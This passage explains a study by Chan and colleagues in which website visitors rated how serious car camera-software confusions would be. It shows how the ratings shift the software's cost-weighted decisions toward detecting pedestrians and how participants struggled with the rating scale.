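Chan and colleagues came closer than any of these institutions to building survey answers into a car. Two of the ten researchers worked for Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD. Between June 2019 and November 2020, visitors to a website rated how serious it would be for a car to confuse one category with another, such as a person with the road. The rating sliders ran from 1 to 1,000,000 times as serious as mistaking a car for a bus. Visitors submitted 5,045 sets of ratings.

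The ratings change what the software "sees". Suppose it gives part of an image a 90 percent chance of being road and a 10 percent chance of being a person. The default rule settles on road. If overlooking a person is 20 times as bad as seeing one who isn't there, the expected costs are

- road: 0.10 × 20 = 2
- person: 0.90 × 1 = 0.9

so the software settles on "person" and the car can brake. In the researchers' tests, the public's ratings led the software to detect clearly more pedestrians at a dangerous distance than the default did, with almost no increase in false alarms.

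Participants who imagined being passengers gave significantly different ratings from those who imagined being outside the car, but the difference changed the processed images only slightly. The survey also avoids the objection about prejudice, because the software distinguishes people from things and does not sort people by age or status. The participants' ratings therefore supply numbers for applying a principle already accepted in rule 7.

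The researchers neither recommend using the ratings in real cars nor advise against it. Those who work in industry think the method could be part of the design process, but point out that safety depends on the whole car, since other components can correct a mistake by the camera software.

The participants also had trouble with the task. Some found the scale baffling, and one began to understand what the ratings meant only after answering several questions. Others rated nearly every confusion as extremely serious, perhaps to make the car more cautious. This had the opposite effect, because only the ratio between the penalties matters. If overlooking a person and imagining one both carry a penalty of 1,000,000, the software behaves as it does by default. The researchers suggest showing people a bird's-eye view of what the car would detect with their ratings, so they can see the consequences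 before they decide.
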